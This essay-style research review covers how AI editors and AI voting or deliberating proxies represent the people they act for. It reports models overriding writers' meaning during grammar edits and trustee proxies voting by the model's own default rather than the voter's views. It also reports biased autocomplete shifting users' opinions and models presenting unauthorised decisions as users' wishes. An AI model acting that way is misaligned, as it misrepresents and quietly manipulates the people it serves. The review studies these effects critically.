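In the editing study, the researchers decided what the models would do to each essay, so self-selection was not an issue. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They gave each model five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand it. The students' second drafts show what the writers themselves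 did with the same comments.

The researchers used *embeddings* to measure how much the meaning changed. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, and it is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar content. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so an essay about hackers taking over cars should lie near other essays about hackers and far from a recipe for soup. The distance between a draft and its revision roughly shows how much the text changed, and the direction suggests what kind of change it was. The researchers reduced these positions to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision.

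The students' arrows are short and point in all directions, while the models' are longer and mostly point the same way, into an area where no student's essay lay. GPT-5-mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least. Word counts show the same difference, with the students keeping most of their vocabulary and the models replacing far more of it. In their general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, replacing first-person argument with impersonal prose.

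However, embeddings mix style with meaning. An essay that loses every "I" and every joke will move on the map even if all its claims stay the same. Long arrows therefore can't prove that the models changed what the students meant, and reading the edits gives better evidence.

One student wrote that introducing self-driving cars slowly would cause "lingering tension", and concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Given the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku changed the conclusion to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready".

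The student's grammar didn't require this edit. The student was cautious because the benefits were too small to make up for the drawbacks. The edit swapped benefits and drawbacks, so the sentence now gives a reason for going ahead and then concludes that America should not. The edit also deleted "perhaps", which made a tentative opinion firm. It then added that America is not ready *until* it can introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages, which turned the student's doubt about whether the cars were worth having into a question of when to introduce them. It also added a claim the student never made, that the tension will last until production costs fall. In the terms used for the boiler letter, this is substitution, although the instruction had asked for less than polishing.

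GPT-5-mini changed the meaning of another essay in the appendix in a similar way. The student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence word for word when revising. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit softened this to "likely" and "in the near term". The edited essay ends with a recommendation for continued, well-regulated testing, whereas the student had recommended spending the time and energy on ordinary cars and driver education instead. This edit weakened a firm claim and Haiku's strengthened a tentative one, but both made the essay more favorable to self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues saw the same shift in other essays.

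The request for grammar edits explains only part of this change. In the main analysis the models also had the expert's comments, and comments about claims and evidence invite changes to both. When the researchers withheld the comments, grammar edits moved the essays much less. On one embedding model's scale, the shift fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini. The instruction for "minimal" edits also told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which goes beyond minimal editing. The study is therefore weaker evidence about pure proofreading than a reader of its abstract would expect. It is better evidence about a probably common case, in which someone pastes in a draft with a teacher's or manager's comments and wants only light edits.

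The peer-review study covers the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software classified 21 per cent of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The study compared AI-generated and human reviews on about 9,000 papers that had one of each. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, a much smaller gap than the "full point" in the study's abstract. The AI-generated reviews also praised or criticised clarity less often and brought up reproducibility more often. But the two reviews of each paper came from different reviewers, so the comparison can't show whether the people who used AI would have given different scores or reasons without it.

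### What later studies add

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, avoided self-selection by having every participant write both with and without AI. In their main study, 1,501 British adults responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from.

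Readers thought the same writers held more extreme opinions in the AI-assisted paragraphs, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and thought the writers were more confident in those opinions, by 7.8 points. Readers also saw less anger and more optimism in the AI-assisted paragraphs. This seems at first to contradict the study of essays about money, where heavy AI use was associated with neutrality.

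The most likely explanation is that the models were given different information. Röttger's writers always gave the model a position, if only as a number, while some of the heavy users in the money study gave it only a question. A model that isn't told what the principal thinks expresses its own default position on the issue, called the *model default*. On money and happiness, that default seems to be a careful account of both sides. A model that is given a position may argue for it more strongly than the principal would. Röttger and colleagues also found that the AI version stayed closer to the writer's paragraph when the model was given that paragraph to rewrite. Across twenty scales, the average difference was then about 5 points, compared with about 10 when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons.

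The models in both studies are no longer the strongest, so the effect might have shrunk since. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models on the narrower question of whether a rewritten sentence expresses the same degree of certainty as the original. (The student's lost "perhaps" is one such change.) When five widely used models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of between 38 and 64 per cent of them, and most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. Larger models did better only sometimes. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. Instructions to preserve the meaning and the certainty reduced the changes in paraphrases from 51 to 40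 per cent. These figures are rough, because a language model judged the sentences and the people who checked its judgements often disagreed with one another about which sentence sounded more certain.

Later work suggests that asking only for grammar corrections is less worrying. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite claims from scientific papers without changing their meaning, then asked eleven other models whether a table or figure supported each claim. Correcting the grammar or improving the fluency made little difference to the answers. Rewriting to persuade was riskier. Human checkers compared a sample of rewrites with the originals and found that about a quarter of those meant to impress reviewers had changed in meaning.

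Researchers who build grammar checkers call unnecessary changes *overcorrection* and have some ways to reduce them. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) partly blames the usual prompt, "correct the grammatical errors," which gives a goal without specifying which edits are allowed. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes generating several corrections of the same text and keeping only the edits that most of them share. This would probably filter out a one-off blunder like the swapped benefits and drawbacks, but it would keep a change that the model makes every time.

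The problem also appears in programming, where researchers can measure it more exactly because they know the smallest change that would fix a bug. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found that even GPT-5.5 rewrote more code than it needed to. Telling models to preserve the original code reduced the excess by about a third, and slightly more of the repairs worked. Prose has no single correct repair to compare with, but the result suggests that much over-editing happens because people don't ask models to preserve the original.

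It is less clear that all models change writing in the same direction. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), text that AI has only edited lacks the uniform style of text that AI wrote, though the edited texts did use "notably" 27 times as often as human ones. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) did find a common shift in rewritten personal stories, away from events as the narrators lived them and towards abstract reflection on them.

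### Whether the writer's approval settles the matter

Letting writers read the edited text and reject it if it's wrong may not be enough to protect their meaning. Röttger's participants had that chance, but they changed the AI's paragraph in only 23 per cent of cases, usually by a few words. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own. Convenience can't explain this preference, because they had already written a paragraph themselves. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

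Röttger and colleagues asked people who had approved AI-written text how they would feel about AI making their politics look more extreme. Most disliked the idea, yet readers thought the text they had approved did this. In a follow-up, a warning that AI tends to exaggerate people's politics made no reliable difference to how often people edited the text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect on the exaggeration. When the researchers instead generated several paragraphs and picked the one whose apparent stance was closest to the writer's, the exaggeration fell by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text also fell, from 59 to 49 per cent. The more faithful text sounded less clear and confident, and people seem to have liked it less for that reason. A company that trains its models on users' approval would therefore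 have little reason to choose the more faithful version.

As the boiler letter shows, reading a draft can change the opinion that the writer then checks it against. In an early demonstration, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant that suggested text as they wrote and was set up to favour one side. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, as Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

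Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, described in Science News's *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. If someone began a sentence with "In my view", a biased assistant might complete it with an argument that the death penalty violates the Constitution. On a five-point scale, people who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who did not. About three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warnings before or after writing did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, and the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

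Digital Watch reports the researchers' explanation that people persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own essays. This can't be the full explanation, because the shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another way an assistant can influence writers. Its participants took only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had picked the ideas they saw. A writer can approve every sentence of such a text without having chosen its subject or emphasis.

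Suppose a writer's opinion is at 2 on a five-point scale, and a model produces a draft that argues for 4. Reading the draft moves the writer to 2.5. The draft is now closer to the writer's opinion, and the writer is more likely to accept it, but it is no closer to what they originally meant. Approval can rise because the text fits the writer's view or because reading it has changed that view, and a click on "accept" doesn't show which.

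Approval still has value, because a writer who knowingly approves a text takes responsibility for it, much as a principal does by ratifying an agent's act. But the text may still not say what the writer originally meant. A change of mind can also be good, and a human editor who prompts one by asking "do you really mean this?" may deserve thanks. But the editor's question leaves the writer's sentence on the page next to the alternative, while a clean new draft removes it.

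The experiments on opinion are also limited as evidence about editing, because the researchers biased the assistants on purpose and the suggestions appeared while people were still writing. An ordinary request to revise a finished draft may affect the writer's opinions less, since the writer has already worked out a position. But it could also affect them more. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones, and an edited essay is longer than a paragraph.

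We could learn more from a writer's approval if the writer recorded their position before seeing the model's text. Röttger's participants did this when they rated each proposition and listed their reasons. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him.

### Writers whom editing may represent better

All of this uses the writer's own text as the standard, which for some people is a poor one. Röttger and colleagues count any difference between how readers see the two paragraphs as a distortion. But someone who is sure of their opinion may write about it so awkwardly that readers think they are unsure. If the edited version makes them sound confident, it gives readers a more accurate idea of what they think, yet the study would still record a distortion.

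There may be many such people in the data, because AI changed the weakest writers' text most. Writers who had seemed unusually hesitant in their own words gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Readers also found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer, the change writers welcomed most. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that language models brought the weakest scientific abstracts up to average but made strong ones worse. Its scores measure writing quality, so they can't show that the improved abstracts were more faithful, though an abstract that nobody can follow conveys little of what its authors meant.

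The argument is strongest for people writing in a second language. Abdulhai and colleagues' user study included only native English speakers, so its findings about voice may not apply to someone who has never had much of a voice in English. In Röttger's study, AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take a writer for a native speaker. That could determine whether a tenant is heard by a landlord who takes broken English as a sign that complaints are safe to ignore.

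But here too, an edit can correct a writer's English and change their meaning. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes one way this happens. A second-language writer may get fluent sentences but lose the examples or manner of arguing they would have used at home. They may also miss other changes, since someone who needs help with "a" and "the" could easily overlook that "perhaps" has gone, or that the drawbacks and benefits have switched places. A short explanation of the changes in their first language would protect them better than rereading the polished text.

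## AI proxies that vote by a person's views or by their interests

An AI *proxy* is a system that votes on a principal's behalf. Because a vote has no wording to improve, the proxy either casts the vote the principal would have cast or substitutes another one. This leaves little room for compromise between the roles of delegate and trustee. Suyash Fulay, Jocelyn Zhu, Deb Roy and Michiel Bakker of MIT compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*. Their delegates predicted how a person would vote, and their trustees estimated which result would be better for that person. On contested questions, the trustees' votes moved towards the model's default.

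### A hundred invented voters

GPT-4o generated demographic details for 100 fictional American voters, then wrote a biography for each. One is Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager in San Diego and a registered Democrat, who volunteers through his church and plays in a local soccer league. The group has 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

Fulay and colleagues had the proxies vote on ten contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. They added five topics on which they judged that experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination. They worded each topic as two opposing statements. For example, one said that the United States should increase immigration, and the other said that it should limit or reduce it.

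The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, to cast the votes. To find each model's default, they asked whether the policy would benefit society as a whole, without supplying a biography. For the delegate votes, they supplied a biography and asked how this person would vote. For the trustee votes, they asked the model to score from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the proposal passed and if it failed, over shorter and longer periods, rather than to predict the person's vote. A formula then turned the scores into a vote.

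### From scores to a vote

The researchers used two formulas. In the discounting method, the model gives each outcome six scores, one for every five-year period over the next thirty years. The total is

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + δ⁴u₄ + δ⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. If δ is 0.5, the second period counts half as much as the first, and the last counts one thirty-second as much. If δ is 1, all six count equally. The proxy works out one total for "yes" and one for "no", and votes yes if the total for "yes" is higher.

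The two-score method asks only for a short-term and a long-term score:

U = a × short + (1 − a) × long

Here *a* is the weight on the short term. Suppose a proposal would raise a commuter's fuel bills now and pay for a good railway later. The model scores "yes" at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" at 60 and 50.

| Weight on the short term (a) | Total for yes | Total for no | Vote |
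|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70 | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 | Yes |

The vote switches at 0.5, although nothing about the commuter or the railway has changed. Whoever sets *a* decides this vote.

The paper writes α for both δ and *a*, although a high δ gives the future more weight and a high *a* gives it less. One of its charts labels the long-term trustee "α = 1", which fits the discounting method but would make the two-score method ignore the long term. Setting *a* to 0 also goes further than setting δ to 1, because it makes the proxy ignore the short term rather than just stop favouring it. The results below average the two methods, so "long-term" covers two somewhat different attitudes to the future.

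The weight matters only when the short and long term point in different directions, as they did for Maria, an invented Republican who looks after her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50, so her vote also flips at 0.5. GPT-4o scored a government pension for everyone over 65 on behalf of Margaret Anne Thompson, a staunch Republican in poor health. It gave "yes" 85 and 90 and "no" 50 and 40, so her trustee votes yes at any weight. Her delegate still votes no, because its vote is based on her belief in self-reliance rather than on her money and health.

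### How far the votes moved

Most of the models' defaults on the contested topics were liberal. For Claude Sonnet, agreement with the default on these topics was 57 per cent among the delegates and 72 per cent among the trustees that gave the long term a high weight. For GPT-4o, it rose from 63 to 83 per cent, and for the smaller models it rose by 11 to 13 points. Averaged over the four models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

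On the topics with expert consensus, the votes mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 points on average, and Claude Haiku's by 4. GPT-4o mini's agreement was lower as a trustee, mainly because its votes on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording.

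Some of these votes make no sense as anyone's judgement. GPT-4o mini's trustees voted yes 100 per cent of the time on a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed, and 97 per cent of the time on a statement that it should *not* be allowed. For Claude Haiku's trustees, the figures were 100 and 86 per cent. These proxies seem to have found a benefit in nearly any proposal.

The models' tendency to agree with statements could explain part of the drift towards the defaults, since most of the contested statements, as originally worded, matched the models' defaults. The paper's appendix lists the votes on every statement. For GPT-4o mini, agreement with the default rose on the original wordings but fell on average on the reversed ones, so its drift may be little more than a tendency to agree. For Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose on both wordings. The tendency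 to agree also doesn't explain the immigration result, because average support for *limiting* immigration fell from about three in ten votes to one in eight.

Republican profiles moved most. On contested topics, their delegates agreed with the model defaults in 19 per cent of votes, and their long-term trustees in 62 per cent. Agreement rose from 78 to 81 per cent for independents and fell from 92 to 86 per cent for Democrats, so the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent for profiles with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent for those above $100,000. The Republican and low-income profiles also moved much closer to the experts on the consensus topics.

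### Whose judgement the scores contain

A model made up all the voters in this study, including Margaret, so nobody can check whether a delegate predicted her vote correctly or whether a pension would have been good for her. The utilities are guesses made by the same model or a different one.

The biographies may also have skewed the simulated votes from the start. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, a 2025 paper on simulated US elections, found that the more of a voter's description a language model wrote, the further the simulated votes shifted to the left. With the fullest descriptions, every state voted Democratic. Fulay and colleagues fixed each profile's party, which must have limited any such shift. Their main comparison doesn't depend on lifelike voters, since the same profile produced a different vote when only the question changed, but the reason for that change still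 needs explaining.

One explanation is that the trustees answered their question correctly. Several of the contested proposals would provide benefits such as healthcare, pensions and housing. A model with no political leaning might conclude that a person on a low income would gain from them, and the votes it cast for that person would then agree more often with a liberal default. Some exceptions fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet's default was against raising the minimum wage, yet its trustees voted for the rise more often than its delegates did. By default, both Claude models also opposed considering race and gender in hiring, but their trustees moved away from that position.

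Personal benefit explains other votes poorly. GPT-4o's delegates predicted that 69 per cent of the profiles would agree that people should eat less meat to help the environment, but its trustees voted yes for all of them. It is hard to see how this result could be personally better for every one of a hundred different people.

The more likely source is the model's general view of the policy. Under a delegate prompt, the model predicts how a Republican would vote on immigration, and the word "Republican" is strong evidence that moves the answer away from the default. Under a trustee prompt, it predicts how immigration would affect this Republican over as much as thirty years. The biography contains almost nothing about that, so the model has to rely on its own account of how immigration affects wages, schools and public finances. It will probably use much the same account for every voter and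 for questions about society as a whole. The biography helps less the further ahead the model has to look, which would explain why the drift grows with the weight on the long term.

The model's default then enters the vote as if it were a fact about the voter. "Long-term utility: 90" looks like information about Margaret, and the reasoning given with it mentions her health and her grandchildren. This formally meets Pitkin's requirement that a representative who departs from someone's wishes give a reason based on that person's interests. But Margaret can't check a forecast about her life in 2055 the way a tenant can immediately judge whether a clause about pets is a good reason to leave out the cat.

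The prompts also define interests narrowly. Where they explain what utility means, they list things like money, relationships, happiness and career. Many people vote for what they think is right for the country, even when it leaves them worse off. A vote that maximises their personal benefit misrepresents them, even if the forecast of that benefit is accurate. Unlike Burke's trustee, who aimed at the good of the nation, Margaret's puts her finances ahead of her principles without asking whether she would.

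The improvement on consensus topics also doesn't show whether the trustees have good judgement. The models' defaults agreed with the experts on nearly all of those statements, so a trustee that weighed the evidence carefully would have cast the same votes as one that fell back on its default. Telling them apart would require questions on which the default is wrong and the experts are right, and the study had almost none.

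### What can be said for trustees

Delegates also have a serious weakness. When a person's view rests on a mistaken belief, voting for that view can work against what the person wants. Suppose someone cares most about the price of food and supports a tariff because they think foreign companies will pay it. A faithful delegate votes for the tariff, and the person's groceries become more expensive.

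Fulay and colleagues link this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they would like to hear. They describe it as giving too much weight to people's immediate preferences, such as the wish for affirmation, and too little to their longer-term interest in accurate information. On this view, a proxy that acts purely as a delegate is sycophantic. They also connect the trustee to "extrapolated volition", the wishes people would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. Other research has found that pleasing people can have delayed harms, such as the one described in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

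The comparison with sycophancy is a good argument against a proxy that keeps quiet about a user's mistake, but it doesn't show that the proxy may correct the mistake on the ballot without asking. The usual remedy for a sycophantic assistant is to make it tell the user the truth. An honest adviser would explain to the shopper that importers tend to pass tariffs on to their customers, and the shopper would still decide how to vote. Lawyers likewise have a duty to be candid with their clients but no right to settle a case without the client's consent.

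That further argument is strongest when the proxy takes the person's aims as given and adds only knowledge. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested something close to this using survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The answers covered their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only these answers and the party each person had voted for, and it recommended a party.

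To judge the advice, Atkinson and Saproza used expert ratings of where the parties stand. They measured the distance between voter and party on each issue, multiplied it by the importance the voter gave that issue, and added up the results. For instance, a voter at 9 on the immigration scale who gives the issue the top importance of 5 has a mismatch of 10 on that issue with a party at 7. Just over half of the voters would have chosen a closer party by following Gemini's advice, and about 12 per cent would have chosen a more distant one. For most of the rest, Gemini recommended the party they had already chosen. The average gain was equivalent to moving about a point and a half closer on one issue of top importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43 per cent more than those with the most, and the least educated gained 32 per cent more than the most educated.

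This is better evidence for trustees than anything in the MIT study, because the preferences belonged to real people and Gemini only had to find a party that shared them. But a vote depends on more than agreement on three issues. A voter may agree with a party about taxes and still think its leaders are incompetent, and the researchers don't claim that everyone who gained by this measure would have been better off.

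Gemini's advice was also skewed. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, while a simple formula using the expert ratings would have recommended it to about 20 per cent. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 per cent, against 5 per cent for the formula. So a model's errors needn't push voters to the left, even if the defaults in the MIT study mostly did. Anyone can look up why the formula chose a party, whereas Atkinson and Saproza could only guess why Gemini chose as it did, suggesting causes such as the large amount of text about the AfD in its training data.

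Defenders of trustees can propose safeguards. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing user choice, visible reasons and a right to override. A voting proxy could likewise let people set the weight *a* and see the scores. Setting *a* would give Maria control because her vote depends on it, but it would give Margaret none, because her trustee votes for the pension whatever value she chooses. She would need to be able to tell the proxy that self-reliance also counts, or to overrule it.

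Another possible check is to compare a trustee with people who have had time to think. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares a language model's influence on users' views with the effect of deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue before giving their opinion. If trustees for Republican voters moved much further on immigration than real Republicans do after such a discussion, that would suggest the model default was influencing them. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that a model could sometimes have the better influence, so a difference would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't prove a fault.

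### How well proxies predict real choices

A delegate has to know how a person would vote, but it needs no theory of their interests. Among tests on real people, the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) comes closest to voting on individual policies. "Augmented democracy" is the idea that software agents could let citizens take part in far more decisions than they have time to study. The thesis used choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six language models were trained on the choices of half the participants, then predicted those of the other half from details such as age, education and political orientation.

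The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 70.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were also usually more accurate than assuming that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side, so their predictions reflected more than party lines. All six were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people. The thesis reprints these figures from a 2024 article, and current models might do better. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for use in a full system of this kind.

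Newer results cover presidential elections, where party loyalty makes votes easier to predict. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the profiles, including ideology, of thousands of Americans who had voted for one of the two main candidates in 2012, 2016 or 2020. The model matched between 82 and 85 per cent of the reported votes. Even at 85 per cent, about one voter in seven would have had a proxy that backed the opposing candidate.

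AI models predict votes much less accurately when they have less information about the voter. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) used GPT-4.1 to predict how 2,882 Americans voted in 2024 from their demographic details, without their party or ideology. It got 61.0 per cent right, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than language models, got 64.8 per cent.

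Proxies should improve with more information about a person, and those based on long interviews do look better at first. The project behind *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews and surveys. According to *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), these agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 72.8 per cent of the time. The people matched their own answers only 79.5 per cent of the time two weeks later, so no proxy could be expected to score 100. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar result for "digital twins" based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, whose accuracy was about 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

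But a proxy can score well while capturing very little about its principal. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared such twins with their human originals on 164 new measures. The twins scored 0.748, where 1 is perfect accuracy. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of the improvement over chance therefore came from general patterns in how people answer. The twins did slightly better at telling people apart, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with their originals' answers, and the correlation was lower still on political questions.

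Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to copy. The model's default therefore affects delegates too, even when they have hundreds of the principal's own answers to work from. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or stronger political views. Trustee prompts also moved the low-income profiles in the MIT study a long way, so both kinds of proxy may serve low-income people worst.

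Extra facts about a voter can make a proxy less fair. Qi and colleagues found that Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 8 to 11 points and overestimated women's, which made the gap between the sexes about three times its real size. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest of these errors by 42 per cent in the 2020 data, with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made errors worse, so withholding personal details does not always help. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community backfired, raising the error for Native American voters from 12 to 26 points in 2020.

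Some of these mistakes might cancel out when the votes are counted. *Generative AI voting* (2024) found that AI proxies represented individuals poorly in complicated votes, such as how to divide a city budget, but that fairer voting methods protected the overall result from many of their errors. Mistakes can cancel out if they are more or less random, but if a model makes the same mistake about most men, as Qi and colleagues point out, counting more men's votes will not remove it. Even when the overall result is sound, a person whose proxy voted the wrong way has still been misrepresented.

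The obvious safeguard is for a proxy to ask its principal when it is unsure how to vote, but current models are bad at knowing when they are unsure. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognise when someone's stated preferences don't settle a choice, and warns that they may then present an unauthorised decision as the user's wish. Asking the model several times doesn't help much either. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of the American voters, including nearly all of those it got wrong.

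## AI representatives that deliberate for absent people

Deliberating for someone is harder than voting for them. In a deliberation, people hear one another's views, object to proposals and sometimes change their minds, so a representative has to guess how an absent person would have reacted to things they never heard. The AI systems that attempt this build on an earlier system in which all participants spoke for themselves.

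### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that helps small groups find common ground. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts statements for the whole group, the participants criticise the most popular draft, and the model revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time when human mediators also wrote statements for the same groups.

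The researchers also checked whether the statements were fair to people who disagreed with most of their group. They used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement with a proposal. If the majority's average position is 0 and the minority's is 1, a statement's position on the line is the weight it gives the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 29 per cent. After the critiques, this rose to 36 per cent, which is more than their share.

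The majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent, so a minority could gain influence over the text while losing members. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that this influence is an average across the experiments, so it is not guaranteed for any particular minority.

The extra weight probably depended on minority members being there to object. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision then moves towards the minority. Results for systems without a round of critiques fit this explanation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented the people who considered themselves a minority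 less well than it represented everyone else.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), discusses the machine's second model, which predicts how each participant would rank the candidate drafts. The system uses these predictions to choose which drafts to show. If the model predicts poorly for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, the statements will favour everyone else. The paper suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. Like the critiques, this safeguard only works for people who are present.

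### Leading the group to the same outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to write critiques on people's behalf. They consider it both too strong and too weak a standard to require that a representative say exactly what the person would have said. It is too strong because much of what people write doesn't affect the result, and too weak because an imperfect copy can make small errors that add up as the discussion goes on.

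Their own standard looks at where the discussion ends. An agent represents someone well if the group reaches an outcome that is worth as much to the participants as the one it would have reached with the person taking part. In simplified notation:

R = max L( E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)] )

ω is the outcome when the person takes part, and ω′ is the outcome when the agent replaces them. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over many runs of the discussion, and L is the distance between the two averages. The "max" picks the largest distance across a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, so an agent can't pass just because its mistakes don't show up under one procedure. R measures a gap, so a perfect representative scores 0.

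Suppose a participant supports a wealth tax but fears that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. If she took part, the group would add a line about this and she would rate the final statement 6 out of 7. If an agent takes her place and raises her worry in different words, and the group produces a statement she would also rate 6, there is no gap between the two ratings. If the agent just approves the draft and the group keeps a statement she would rate 4, the gap is 2.

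The data came from 1,662 discussions that followed the Habermas Machine's procedure and involved 2,290 people in total. Jarrett and colleagues used 1,332 discussions for training and 330 for testing. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict the critique a person wrote of a draft statement. The models received the question, the draft, the person's opinion, and what that person had written about other questions. They tested the models on people whose writing was not in the training data. Models given a person's earlier writing did much better than those given only demographic details or only the person's level of agreement with other proposals.

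One participant in the data was actually worried about a wealth tax. Before training, the larger model wrote a critique that questioned the need for the tax at all. After training, it wrote a critique that supported the draft and added that a severe tax would make people leave. The small trained model wrote only a generic reply that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well.

The researchers then replaced real critiques with artificial ones and let the mediating model revise the draft. They used another model to estimate how much each participant would agree with the result. Critiques from untrained models lowered these estimates significantly, while those from trained models lowered them little or not at all. This held whether the agents replaced one member of a group or all of them.

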